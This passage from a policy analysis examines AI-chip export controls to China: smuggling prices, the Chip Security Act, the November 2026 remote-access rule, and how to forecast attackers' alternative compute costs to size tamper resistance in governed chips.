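Server prices nearly doubled after the Super Micro arrests. Pan, Mo and Chen reported for Reuters on 30 April 2026 that prices had been climbing since early in the year, then rose sharply as the crackdown dried up black-market supply. Seizures alone could hardly explain the increase. If servers cost $550,000 in the US and smugglers had no other costs, they would have to lose 45% of their servers to justify a $1 million price, up from about 4% a few months earlier. More likely, some suppliers quit and the others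 raised their margins.

The crackdown was one of several causes of the price rise in China. Reuters' sources also mention strong demand from Chinese technology companies. Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* adds a Chinese customs freeze on chips that buyers could lawfully import, and reports that servers with five-year-old A100s had tripled in price to as much as 600,000 yuan ($82,000). Chips were also getting scarcer everywhere, and the open-market rent for a B300 rose about 70% in the year to October 2026. Enforcement probably explains a good part of the rise in China, but we can't tell how much from these figures.

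Further enforcement pressure depends on the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls. Congress raised its budget by 23% for fiscal 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, and the administration has asked for $450 million for 2027. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even this funding would fully close the bureau's resource gap.

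### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would add location checks to this system. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would require exporters to secure each advanced chip with a mechanism that shows whether someone has diverted it. Rehman reads the text as offering about four options, including periodic on-site audits and timing-based location checks. Exporters would need only one, chosen by the Commerce Department.

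The bill gives the department a year after enactment to impose this requirement, up from 180 days in the May 2025 version. The department would also have a year to write a rule on reporting chips that fail their checks or show signs of tampering. For stronger mechanisms, it would have two years to complete an assessment and up to two more to make them compulsory. On 18 November 2026 negotiators were still discussing the bill as part of the annual defence bill, whose final text Rehman expected in December. If Congress enacted it that month, basic checks would be due by December 2027, and stronger mechanisms might not arrive until late 2030.

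Much depends on which option the department chooses. Rehman objects that "periodic" audits need not be surprise visits, and smugglers have already fooled scheduled ones. Avellar and Grunewald describe how the Super Micro defendants allegedly filled a data centre with non-working replicas with real-looking serial numbers, while one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Tavenner describes work by Georgetown researchers who compared physical inspections with timing-based checks in more than 10 million simulated scenarios. Inspections did not catch more diverted chips per dollar in any of them.

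Timing-based location checks would raise the price of a smuggled chip more than increasing the seizure rate by a few percentage points would. A smuggler would have to defeat or spoof the chip's location check as well as deliver the chip. Smuggling would therefore no longer be a separate alternative to breaking a governed chip, except for chips exported before the deadline.

### Renting chips abroad

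Until November 2026, Chinese companies could generally rent advanced chips in other countries, though some users and uses were restricted. A company that rents doesn't have to get chips through customs and has no restricted hardware on its books.

Renting chips may cost more than buying smuggled ones if a developer needs them for several years. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026) gives an index price of $7.19 an hour for a B300 in late November, or about $63,000 for a year of constant use. A smuggled B300 cost about $125,000 in April, including its share of the server. If rents fall by 18% a year, as the A100's have, and an owner pays $1 an hour for power and space, renting costs less in total for about two years. Owning costs less from the third year on, even with no resale value. The comparison mixes prices from different months, but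 it suggests that renting mainly suits developers who want the newest chips and expect to replace them soon.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the rule that now restricts remote access. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, the day the government published it. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or any other country under a US arms embargo. A Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore therefore counts as Chinese. The rule also applies when a data centre takes on such customers after the chips have arrived.

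"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Linked data centres count as one. A project that wanted 10,000 H100s would have to spread them over at least 14 unconnected sites with no other Chinese customers. That might work for running models but would be very awkward for training one.

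Separately, advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand now need a licence unless the buyer's ultimate parent is American. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. BIS is taking public comments until 19 January, so the threshold could still change.

The rule works only if data centres know who their customers are, and a front company that can buy servers can presumably rent them too. Avellar and Grunewald suggest auditing how much capacity cloud companies provide to each customer, and rate the likely effectiveness as medium. Nobody uses such audits for export controls yet.

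Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, shows how heavily some developers rely on this route. In July 2026 a White House official, Michael Kratsios, accused it of using Nvidia's GB300s in Thailand, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026). On 6 November, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026) described its search for capacity in Europe, which was still open to it. Moonshot dropped a $150 million rental deal within days of the new rule, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. At the November index price, that sum would have rented about 2,400 B300s for a year.

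Moonshot now expects to take a year or more between major models, up from six months, if it loses all overseas compute, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Its rival Z.AI may have to delay its next flagship model into 2027, but the rule is not the only cause. Z.AI was already behind schedule, partly because American companies had made it harder for others to train on their models' answers.

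Elsewhere, by contrast, the index rental price of a B300 fell 7% between the end of October and 24 November, as Asian data centres that had counted on Chinese customers offered their spare capacity to American ones. The price had already begun to fall in October, before the rule, so some of the decline has other causes. The direction still fits the earlier prediction for a closure aimed at one country's buyers.

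### Lawful sales that open and close

While the US government was restricting smuggled and rented chips, it was also changing its position on which chips Nvidia could legally sell to China, and the Chinese government was changing its position on which ones its companies could buy.

| Date | Change | Effect on Chinese buyers' options |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | US restricts advanced chips | Narrower |
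| October 2023 | US tightens the restrictions | Narrower |
| January 2025 | US publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme | Narrower, on paper |
| April 2025 | US requires licences for the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to meet the earlier limits | Narrower |
| May 2025 | US stops enforcement of the AI Diffusion Rule | Wider |
| July 2025 | US lifts the H20 restriction | Wider |
| After July 2025 | China restricts H20 imports | Narrower |
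| January 2026 | China clears three large companies to buy the more powerful H200, which the US allows with a 25% tariff | Wider |
| Around mid-2026 | Chinese customs holds up lawfully approved chips | Narrower |
| November 2026 | US restricts remote access | Narrower |

Eight of these changes fall between January 2025 and November 2026. At that rate, about twenty would fall within a five-year service life. The changes went in both directions, so a designer extrapolating from any three of them would often have predicted the next one wrongly. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that this inconsistency makes it hard for America's suppliers and allies to plan.

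The H20 episode is the closest thing to an experiment on how a legal supply of chips affects smuggling. China had imported almost $18 billion of H20s before April 2025, or about 220,000 H100-equivalents. During the three months that the US restricted H20 sales, smugglers reportedly moved over $1 billion of other Nvidia chips into the country. Epoch AI says grey-market demand seemed to fall when the US eased the restriction, but it is unclear whether demand recovered after China itself blocked the H20. Buyers evidently treat legal and smuggled chips as substitutes to some degree, but one three-month episode isn't enough to show how closely.

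A lawful route to chips stays open only while both the US and Chinese governments allow it. The Institute for Security and Technology judged in February 2026 that H200 sales would ease Chinese developers' compute shortage in the short term, but that relief depended on Chinese customs letting the chips in. A forecast therefore needs to account for Beijing's decisions as well as Washington's.

Export controls can also loosen on some chips while enforcement tightens on others. In 2026 the US allowed H200 sales while prosecuting smugglers of Blackwells, and a May memo confirmed that the Blackwell ban still stood. As a result, a governed chip about as fast as an H200 would have needed less tamper resistance, and one as fast as a B300 would have needed more.

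### The effect on required resistance

The invented smuggling prices show how these policies combine. Suppose a governed chip sells for $25,000 in China, as in the earlier example, and only smugglers sell an equally fast ungoverned one. The required resistance, R, is then the smuggled price minus $25,000. Now suppose Washington also allows lawful sales of the ungoverned chip at $32,000 plus a 25% tariff, a total of $40,000.

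| Share of smuggled chips seized | R with no lawful route | R with lawful sales at $40,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $11,667 | $11,667 |
| 40% | $30,000 | $15,000 |

Tighter enforcement raises the smuggled price by half, but it raises R by more than 150%. Opening the lawful route then halves R, because no buyer would pay a smuggler $55,000 for a chip sold lawfully at $40,000. At the lower seizure rate, the lawful route has no effect because smuggled chips are still cheaper. The effect also depends on quantity, since a quota of a few thousand H200s would not meet the demand of a buyer who wanted a hundred thousand.

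Where the attacker gets the governed chip also matters. If it isn't on sale in China, the attacker has to smuggle it as well, and enforcement makes both chips more expensive. With the same $3,000 of handling, a smuggled governed chip costs $31,111 at a 10% seizure rate and $46,667 at 40%, so R rises only from $5,556 to $8,333. The attacker could avoid most of that added cost by breaking governed chips in a third country and using them from there over the internet. Border enforcement therefore adds most to the incentive to break governed chips that are lawfully in China, or anywhere else the attacker can use them without moving them.

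Real prices show how fast R, the required resistance, can rise. Suppose Nvidia had been selling governed B300s lawfully in China at the US list price, about $69,000 each including a share of the server. In late 2025, an attacker who needed Nvidia chips could have bought a smuggled B300 for about $71,000. R would have been under $3,000, and almost any physical protection would have been adequate. By the end of April 2026, the smuggled chip cost $125,000, which would have put R at about $56,000. The smuggled price less than doubled in about five months, but the required resistance would have risen about twentyfold.

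Closing the rental route adds to this in two ways. A buyer who wanted a B300 for one year and could not resell it would pay about $134,000 for a smuggled one, including power and space, instead of $63,000 in rent. Other former renters would also bid for the same smuggled chips, so today's black-market price is probably too low an estimate of the alternative's cost after the 90 days. Licences for existing data centres, or a lawful supply of H200s that China lets in, would bring that cost back down.

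## How can the cheapest future route be forecast?

Closing the rental route sends some buyers to smugglers, and a crackdown on smuggling sends some buyers to Huawei. A designer who forecasts each route separately will therefore misestimate the alternative cost, a(t), even if each forecast is good on its own. The forecast also has to run until at least mid-2033, when the first chips in the fast case described earlier will have been in service for five years.

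A workable procedure has five steps:

1. List every way the attacker could get ungoverned compute, including routes that are closed today but might reopen.
2. For each route and each year of service, estimate the price, the number of units the attacker could get and the delay before delivery. Use ranges.
3. Identify events that would move several routes at once, and estimate how likely each event is.
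4. Fill the attacker's order from the cheapest route upwards. The price of the last unit is the alternative cost for that year.
5. Repeat this for many combinations of events and prices, calculate the required resistance, R, each time, and keep the whole spread of results.

A spreadsheet can handle a few scenarios, and a simple simulation can handle thousands. The hard part is choosing the inputs.

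### Prices, capacities and delays

Trends are a reasonable guide to things that change slowly, such as chip performance per dollar, but a poor guide to policy. If policy changes keep occurring at random at the recent rate of about four a year, the chance of a year without one is about 2%. A forecast that holds today's rules fixed for five years will therefore almost certainly be wrong. It is better to estimate the chance that each route is open in each year.

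The width of forecast ranges should reflect past errors. Forecasts of Huawei's output were off by factors of two to five within about a year, so a range of 20% either way for 2031 is not credible.

Capacity is the number of units left for this attacker after other buyers have taken theirs. A factory that makes 300,000 chips offers little to a newcomer if larger customers have already reserved them.

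Delay is easiest to treat as a cost. Suppose each year of waiting for a chip costs the attacker $10,000. A domestic chip that costs $45,000 and takes eight months to arrive then has an effective price of about $51,700. Tampering also takes time, and if the research needed to break governed chips takes two years, the delay adds $20,000 per chip to the cost of tampering. An analyst who counts delay for the alternatives but not for tampering will ask for too much protection.

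The length of a price spike matters for the same reason. A six-month closure will rarely justify starting a two-year research project, but it may well justify using an existing method.

### Why average prices mislead

Suppose the attacker can choose among three routes, each able to fill the whole order. In any given year, an ungoverned chip from each route is equally likely to cost $20,000 or $60,000, and it lasts as long as a governed one. Each route costs $40,000 per chip on average, but the attacker buys from the cheapest and pays $60,000 only when all three are expensive at once. If the routes' costs are independent, that happens one time in eight, and the cheapest route costs $25,000 on average.

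Now suppose that a single policy moves all three prices together. Each route still averages $40,000, but all three are expensive half the time.

The routes' costs are probably partly correlated. Suppose strict and lenient policies are equally likely. Each route has a three-in-four chance of being expensive under a strict policy and a one-in-four chance under a lenient one. Given the policy, the routes' costs are independent.

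| How the routes move | Average price of the cheapest | Chance that all three are expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | $25,000 | 12.5% |
| Partly together | $28,750 | 22% |
| Always together | $40,000 | 50% |

If a new governed chip costs $25,000, R is $35,000 when all three routes are expensive and −$5,000 otherwise. Calculating R from an average price gives neither figure. The average price of a single route, $40,000, gives an R of $15,000, less than half of what the chip needs when all three routes are expensive. Even the correct average for the cheapest of three independent routes, $25,000, gives an R of zero. A designer who relies on it might leave out protection that the chip will need one time in eight.

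Correlation between routes therefore changes how often a chip needs strong protection, but not how much protection it needs in a bad year. A designer who misjudges this correlation can misestimate that frequency by a factor of four, even with perfect forecasts for each route.

A chip is also in service for several years. If prices are drawn anew each year, the chance that all three routes are expensive in at least one of five years is 49% for independent routes and 97% for routes that always move together. If the first year's prices last for the whole service life, the chances stay at 12.5% and 50%. A year in which all three routes are expensive does less harm if it comes late, because the chip has less compute left to steal.

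### What moves several routes at once

Nobody has enough price history to measure how closely these routes move together. Large-scale smuggling seems to date only from about 2023, and the press reports black-market prices only sporadically. Good measurements for each pair of routes still wouldn't show how often all the routes are expensive at once. In the example, every pair is uncorrelated whether the number of expensive routes is always even or always odd, but all three are never expensive together in the even case and are expensive together one time in four in the odd case.

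Listing the causes works better. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute does this for a related problem. He lists 15 pathways by which governments might lose the ability to restrain AI development, and marks where one causes another or makes its effects worse. If states refuse international verification, for example, governments find it harder to locate existing chips, track new production and trust on-chip monitoring. Some effects run both ways, since large numbers of untracked chips also make states less willing to accept verification.

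Barnett also grades the pathways by how easily governments could reverse them. A refusal to allow verification is reversible, while the spread of untracked hardware is difficult to undo. A price forecast also needs to account for reversibility, because reversibility determines how long a change lasts. The US government can reopen foreign rental with a new rule, but it can't retrieve chips that have already reached China.

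A similar grid for compute prices follows from the mechanisms in earlier sections. Its entries give the likely direction of price changes for a buyer in China, not measured effects.

| Event | Smuggled chips | Rented chips | Chinese-made chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crackdown on smugglers | Dearer | Somewhat dearer | Dearer now, cheaper later if investment rises |
| US closure of foreign rental | Dearer | Unavailable or much dearer | Dearer now, cheaper later if investment rises |
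| Lawful US sales of powerful chips | Cheaper | Cheaper | Cheaper now, dearer later if investment falls |
| Worldwide memory shortage | Dearer | Dearer | Dearer |
| Better Chinese HBM yields | Cheaper | Cheaper | Cheaper |

Within each row, prices mostly move in the same direction in the short run. This would happen even if no government acted on several routes at once, because buyers who lose one route turn to the others. Treating the prices as independent is therefore a bad default, and it errs in the dangerous direction because it makes years when every route is expensive look rarer than they are.

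Some effects in the last column reverse once investment responds. A simulation should therefore let an event's effect on domestic supply change sign after a delay, which a single fixed correlation can't represent.

### When no route is big enough

Each real route has a limited supply. In another invented example, the attacker can rent 20,000 units at $25,000 each, buy 40,000 smuggled ones at $30,000 each, and buy 30,000 domestic ones at $45,000 each. The rental price covers the same years of use as a purchase.

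A buyer who wants 15,000 units can rent them all at $25,000 each. A buyer who wants 80,000 has to rent 20,000, smuggle 40,000 and buy the last 20,000 domestically at $45,000 each. The right benchmark for this buyer is $45,000, not the average price of $32,500, because the first governed chip the buyer unlocks replaces a domestic chip. A buyer who wants 100,000 runs out of alternatives after 90,000, so the benchmark for the remaining 10,000 is what the compute is worth to that buyer.

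A government desperate for compute will probably use every route at once, and comparing tampering with the cheapest alternative allows for this. Such a government has already exhausted the cheap routes, so the cost of tampering should be compared with the price of the most expensive unit of compute it still buys, or with the value of the next unit it can't get.

A large order can greatly change the answer. If the attacker can also buy 30,000 governed chips at $25,000 each, the buyer of 80,000 units could unlock them to replace 20,000 domestic chips, saving $20,000 on each, and 10,000 smuggled chips, saving $5,000 on each. The total saving is $450 million. This buyer should spend no more than that on research and labour, which rules out Petrie's billion-dollar project.

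The buyer of 100,000 units would use 10,000 of the governed chips to fill the shortfall and the other 20,000 to replace domestic chips. If each missing unit is worth $100,000, the total gain is $1.15 billion, which makes the same project worth its cost. This buyer wants 25% more compute, but the amount worth spending on the project is more than 150% higher. The $100,000 is a guess, as any such figure for a government must be, so a forecast should try several values.

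Limited capacity also changes the effect of closing a route. When the cheapest route could supply everything, closing any other made no difference. With these capacities, the benchmark for a buyer who wants 50,000 units is $30,000, the price of smuggled chips. Closing the domestic route would not affect that buyer, but closing the rental route would force them to get the last 10,000 units from the domestic market, raising the benchmark to $45,000.

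Competing buyers can raise costs as much as the closure of a route can. If others take half the units on every route, a buyer who wants 40,000 faces a cost of $45,000 instead of $30,000.

### How much compute the attacker will want

The size of the order also needs a forecast, and it can rise or fall. In Sytsma's model, the costs of acquiring an AI capability fall as hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads, so more actors try to acquire it. The gap widens between the number who want the capability and the number a control regime will tolerate, until enforcement may cost more than the regime can sustain.

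The model concerns AI capabilities rather than chips, but better algorithms reduce the number of chips an attacker needs for a fixed purpose. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At a factor of 3, a project that needs 80,000 units today would need about 27,000 next year and 9,000 the year after. If the prices and capacities above stayed constant, its benchmark would fall from $45,000 to $30,000 and then to $25,000.

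A company trying to keep up with the frontier faces the opposite problem. If it wants 15,000 units today and its demand grows 2.5-fold a year, it will want 37,500 next year and about 94,000 the year after. Its benchmark rises from $25,000 to $30,000, and then it runs out of alternatives. In the same market, the protection needed against this company therefore rises over time, while the protection needed against the other attacker falls. A designer concerned about both should forecast them separately, because an average would not be accurate for either.

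Sytsma's account of enforcement suggests another link between the routes. If the number of would-be buyers grows faster than the authorities' capacity to watch them, each smuggler is less likely to be caught, and smuggled chips get cheaper without any change in policy. Sytsma recommends investing in enforcement whose cost rises slowly as the number of actors grows. Automated location checks seem to fit that description better than in-person audits.

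### How a forecast of code-breaking costs turned out

Cryptographers have long had a similar problem. A company chooses a key length when it encrypts a document, but the document may have to stay secret for twenty years while attacks get cheaper. *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes* (Lenstra and Verheul, 2001) proposed choosing the key length by projecting the cost of an attack to the end of that period.

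Their method takes four inputs: how long the protection must last, how much safety the user wants, how fast attackers' computing power will grow and how fast attack methods will improve. For the level of safety they used a familiar standard. They assumed that DES, a US encryption standard from 1977, was secure enough for commercial use until 1982, when breaking it took about 500,000 Mips Years. (A Mips Year is a year's work by a DEC VAX 11/780, an early minicomputer.) They then assumed that a dollar buys twice as much computing every 18 months and that attackers' budgets double every ten years. The effort that counts as out of reach in year y is

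E(y) = 500,000 × 2^((y − 1982)/1.5) × 2^((y − 1982)/10) Mips Years

Many systems use RSA, which an attacker can break by factoring a large number into two primes. Lenstra and Verheul also assumed that better factoring methods would halve the work of breaking RSA every 18 months. Together, their assumptions imply that attackers become 2.7 times as strong against a fixed RSA key each year. A company that wanted protection until 2020 therefore needed a key of at least 1,881 bits, about twice the 952 bits recommended for 2000. Readers could replace any of the default assumptions. Lenstra later simplified the method to use fewer inputs (Giry and Bulens, 2020, *Cryptographic Key Length Recommendation*).

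The projections greatly overestimated how easy the attacks they covered would become. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) reports that a team at the AI company Cognition factored RSA-260, a 260-digit number, on 3 September 2026. The run took 13.5 years of GPU time and cost roughly $400,000. On Lenstra and Verheul's assumptions, the work required should have halved 18 times since 1999, to about eight years on a single 450 MHz PC, which is many thousands of times slower than a modern GPU. The 2026 team used AI to speed up the engineering, but its factoring method was the one Lenstra and Verheul had built into their formula.

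Sixteen days later, according to *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026), Stephen Weis factored a slightly larger, 896-bit number with Anthropic's Claude. Lenstra and Verheul's table recommends about that size for 1998, some 28 years before this first public break. They had good reason to be cautious, because they assumed that secret research was years ahead of published work.

Larger keys show the same pattern. The table's recommended key length is 1,028 bits for 2002 and 2,054 bits for 2023. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports new ways to forge signatures and factor keys at 1,024 bits, while keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation* estimates that breaking a 1,024-bit key would cost $30 million in computing, and that 2,048-bit keys are still about a hundred billion times beyond the reach of ordinary computers.

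Lenstra and Verheul tested their trend by starting from the record factorisations of 1988 and 1994 instead of the 1999 record, and the recommended key sizes barely changed. The trend had fitted eleven years of data, but it did not continue over the next 27.

The more serious threat now comes from quantum computers, which Lenstra and Verheul excluded because it was unclear whether anyone could build a large one. In 2019, researchers estimated that factoring a 2,048-bit RSA number would take 20 million physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. By 2025 the estimate was below one million, according to *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* (2026). These are estimates of the resources needed, not demonstrations. Lenstra and Verheul also warned that "a single bright idea" could upset their projections. On 2 December 2026, US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed findings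 affecting "some cryptography currently in use", but named no algorithm. Stone (2026), in *Has AI Broken RSA-2048 Encryption?*, found no public evidence of a break in RSA-2048.

A chip designer can copy the procedure, but the cautious assumption is reversed. In cryptography, it is safe to assume that attacks will get cheaper quickly, because that leads to longer keys. A chip designer who assumes that Chinese chips will get cheaper quickly will set a lower R and build a chip that is easier to tamper with, so it is more cautious to assume that the alternatives will stay scarce.

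A cryptographer who overlooks an attack chooses a key that is too short, but overlooking an alternative route leads a chip designer to build in more protection than necessary, because an extra route can only lower a(t). For example, someone forecasting in early 2023 could easily have left out large-scale smuggling and would have overestimated R. The dangerous mistake is to count on a route that later closes, because that can leave the chip with too little protection.

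Lenstra and Verheul measured attacks mainly in computing operations and avoided dollar comparisons because these depend on subjective choices that change over time. When they did convert their figures to equipment costs, the recommended RSA key for 2020 fell from 1,881 bits to 1,472. Chip designers can't avoid these subjective choices, because a forecast of a(t) consists of prices.

### Signs to watch

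No tested set of leading indicators for these routes seems to exist. The table lists candidates that follow from how each route works.

| Route | Signs of cheaper or larger supply | Signs of dearer or smaller supply |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-made chips | More HBM wafer starts, better yields, on-time delivery of large orders | Rising price quotes, rationing, the end of foreign memory stocks |
| Smuggled chips | More sellers offering large lots, a shrinking premium over US prices | Arrests of major suppliers, bigger enforcement budgets, deadlines for location checks |
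| Rented chips | Licences for data centres with Chinese customers, new capacity outside the rules | Cancelled contracts, a lower threshold for "significant" compute, stricter identity checks |
| Lawful imports | US licences followed by Chinese customs clearance | Draft restrictions, shipments stuck at customs |
| Older chips | Owners abroad selling off their fleets | Rising rents for old models, the end of software support |

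The signs give very different amounts of notice. An extra HBM wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished chip, so production data can show extra supply before it reaches buyers. Arrests come without warning. The US rule on remote access took effect on the day it was published, but Congress was considering a bill on the subject at least nine months earlier.

A low premium on smuggled chips shows that a route is working now, but it is weaker evidence that the route will stay cheap, because the premium may depend on a few large suppliers whom the authorities will soon arrest. The low price of smuggled B300 servers in late 2025 might have suggested an open and reliable route, but the price nearly doubled within months.

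The most useful signs are developments that would change which route is cheapest. For a buyer who needs fast memory, matching an H100 costs about $27,000 with Huawei's 910C and $74,000 with its new 950DT. A smuggled B300 cost about $125,000 in April. Since a B300 rents for about 2.6 times as much as an H100, that is roughly $48,000 per H100 equivalent. The prices come from different months, and the B300 figure includes a share of the server while the Ascend figures do not, but it is fairly clear that the 910C is cheapest, followed by smuggled chips and then the 950DT.

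Smuggled chips therefore become the cheapest route for this buyer when the supply of foreign memory used in the 910C runs out. R for a $25,000 governed chip then rises to about $23,000, not to the $49,000 calculated earlier from Ascends alone. The $49,000 figure still applies if a buyer can't get enough smuggled chips, or if a crackdown pushes the price of a B300 above about $194,000.

Higher yields in Chinese memory production could change the order again. The 950DT costs about $25,000 more than the version with slow memory. If memory accounts for the whole difference and CXMT raises its yields from 25% to 70%, the 950DT's price could fall from $37,000 to about $21,000. Matching an H100 would then cost $42,000, slightly less than a smuggled B300, and R would be about $17,000. The price would fall this far only if Huawei passed on the entire saving, which is unlikely during a shortage. An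 analyst following this route should therefore watch the 950DT's price and availability as well as CXMT's yields.

Lawful sales could become cheaper than all of these routes within weeks, but only if the US and Chinese governments both allow them. A US licence without Chinese customs clearance should barely change the forecast.

Barnett argues that governments have no reliable indicators to warn them before they reach a point of no return in controlling AI, partly because nobody knows how much untracked hardware would be too much. Compute prices are easier to follow because buyers reveal them when they pay, but by the time prices rise, it is too late to strengthen the chips already in data centres.

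## How much tamper resistance should be built in?

A designer has to turn a wide range of possible prices into a single level of protection. If that level is too low, attackers will break the chips when other compute gets expensive. If it is too high, every buyer pays for protection that most chips never need. The best level minimises the total of the two costs:

T(k) = C(k) + H × P(k)

C(k) is the cost per chip of building in a cost-to-break of k. P(k) is the chance that the required resistance, R, rises above k during the chip's service life. H is the harm per chip if attackers then break it.

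In the earlier example, R peaks at $15,000 if the alternative's price stays level or falls, at about $34,000 if it rises 40% a year, and at $76,000 if it triples at the end of year one. Suppose these three price paths have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and each broken chip does $2,000 of harm. The probabilities, the harm figure and the protection costs in the table are invented.

| Cost-to-break | Protection cost | Chance of a break | Expected harm | Total |
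|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 100% | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Just above $15,000 | $150 | 50% | $1,000 | $1,150 |
| Just above $34,000 | $400 | 20% | $400 | $800 |
| Just above $76,000 | $1,100 | 0% | $0 | $1,100 |

The middle level of tamper resistance is the best choice. Going up a level costs another $700 and removes a 20% chance of a break, which is worthwhile if a break would cause more than $3,500 of harm per chip. Going down a level saves $250 but adds a 30% chance of a break, which makes sense only if the harm is below about $830. The middle level is therefore best over a fourfold range of harm, which is useful because nobody can estimate harm precisely. If the harm is $2,000, the top level is better only if the chance of a tripling exceeds 35%.

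The calculation assumes that attackers break every chip once R exceeds k, but many chips will never reach anyone who wants to break them. If attackers get hold of one chip in twenty, the harm from that chip has to justify the cost of protecting all twenty, so the threshold rises from $3,500 to $70,000 per broken chip.

It also treats late and early breaks as equally harmful. In the tripling path, the middle level holds until the end of year one, when a chip has four of its five years left. If harm is proportional to the remaining compute, the threshold for the top level rises from $3,500 to about $4,400.

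### Why the harm is hard to price

Breaking a governed chip does harm mainly by giving the attacker compute they could not otherwise have obtained, and by damaging a treaty or export rule when others learn that its controls have failed. The attacker's saving is a poor measure of this harm, because an attacker who breaks a governed chip instead of buying a domestic one saves money but may do the same work.

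Harm is therefore likely to be greatest when alternatives are scarce, which is also when R is high. Suppose a broken chip does $1,000 of harm in the path where prices rise 40% a year and $5,000 in the path where they triple. The totals for the three levels of protection become $1,450, $1,400 and $1,100, so the top level has the lowest total. A designer who used the average harm over those two paths, $2,600, would choose the middle level.

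Harm may also grow faster than the number of broken chips. Tavenner equates the 450,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025 with one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. A few hundred unlocked chips scattered among small firms could not do the work of such a machine, but several hundred thousand under one owner might. If harm grows with the square of the number of chips, and 10,000 broken chips do $20 million of harm ($2,000 each), then 100,000 do $2 billion ($20,000 each). The top level of protection is then easily worth its cost. Breaking ten times as many chips also cuts the attacker's research cost per chip by nine-tenths, so harm per chip is highest when the attacker's cost per chip is lowest.

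Harm could instead level off if the attacker needs only a fixed amount of compute for a particular project. Either way, a single figure for harm per chip depends on an unstated assumption about how many chips one attacker will collect.

Whoever chooses the level of tamper resistance may not suffer the harm from tampering. Anderson (2020), in *Tamper Resistance*, a chapter of his textbook *Security Engineering*, expects makers of security chips to spend only as much as certification requires and to game the requirements. A chipmaker that chose its own level would count fines, lost licences and damage to its reputation, which could come to far less than the harm to the public. A regulator who wants the level to be based on the harm to the public has to set the requirement.

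### What protection costs

The three invented protection costs are 0.6%, 1.6% and 4.4% of the price of a $25,000 chip. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would tolerate a cost increase of 1–2% in typical circumstances, 5% to satisfy a regulation and 20% with high-level backing. If they are right, developers would tolerate all three protection costs under a regulation, but their guess is only about what buyers would accept and isn't evidence of what protection actually costs.

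Official cost estimates cover only the lightest kind of protection. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the location-check bill would require $12 million of agency spending from 2026 to 2031, for the equivalent of ten extra staff. The office expects companies to spend less than $214 million a year on supplying information, but it does not count exporters' costs of meeting licence requirements, which could include paying for the security mechanisms. A June 2026 amendment text (House Rules Committee, 2026) would have the Commerce Department analyse those costs. Nvidia's reported assurance that tracking is feasible does not settle the matter either, since Newsroom America reports that the company's representatives never put anything in writing.

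The main published figure for protection built into the silicon is the die area it takes up. Petrie estimates that each of his security blocks needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion. If that area would otherwise have contributed its share of the chip's $25,000 price, losing it costs $125 per chip.

Ansari thinks the transistor budget is too small. Makers of smartcards and payment terminals have found that defences against voltage glitches and attackers who measure a chip's power use take up area, power and design effort. Ansari doesn't give a corrected figure, but if each block had to be ten times as large, 10,000 of them would take 5% of the die and cost $1,250 per chip. The designer could instead keep to 0.5% of the die and fit only 1,000 blocks.

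Part of this objection does not apply to Petrie's main design, whose blocks store only a public key, so an attacker who measures their power use learns nothing secret. The objection applies better to his variants that store secrets, and to glitch detectors, which any of the designs might need. Petrie's defence against glitches relies partly on an attacker having to fool thousands of separate circuits, and it weakens if there is room for only a tenth as many. The dispute will probably last until someone builds and tests a block.

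Petrie and Aarne describe a different approach, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG. A small processor that outsiders can audit checks what the AI chip is doing, and a sealed enclosure protects both. The enclosure either shows evidence of tampering or permanently disables the chip when it detects an intrusion. The design uses little of the AI chip's own silicon but affects much of the equipment around it.

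Cooling is one difficulty, because a chip such as Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat. A barrier between the chip and its cooling plate has to be very thin and conduct heat well. A larger enclosure can contain the cooling plate too, but then air or liquid has to pass through the enclosure's wall without giving an attacker a way in.

Data that leaves the enclosure needs encryption. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encryption would take about 0.5% of an H100's computing power for traffic with the rest of its server, about 3% for the fast links between chips, and about 11% for all memory traffic. On a $25,000 chip, those shares are worth $125, $750 and $2,750. Dedicated circuits could reduce this overhead, and an enclosure that also contains the memory could avoid most of the 11%.

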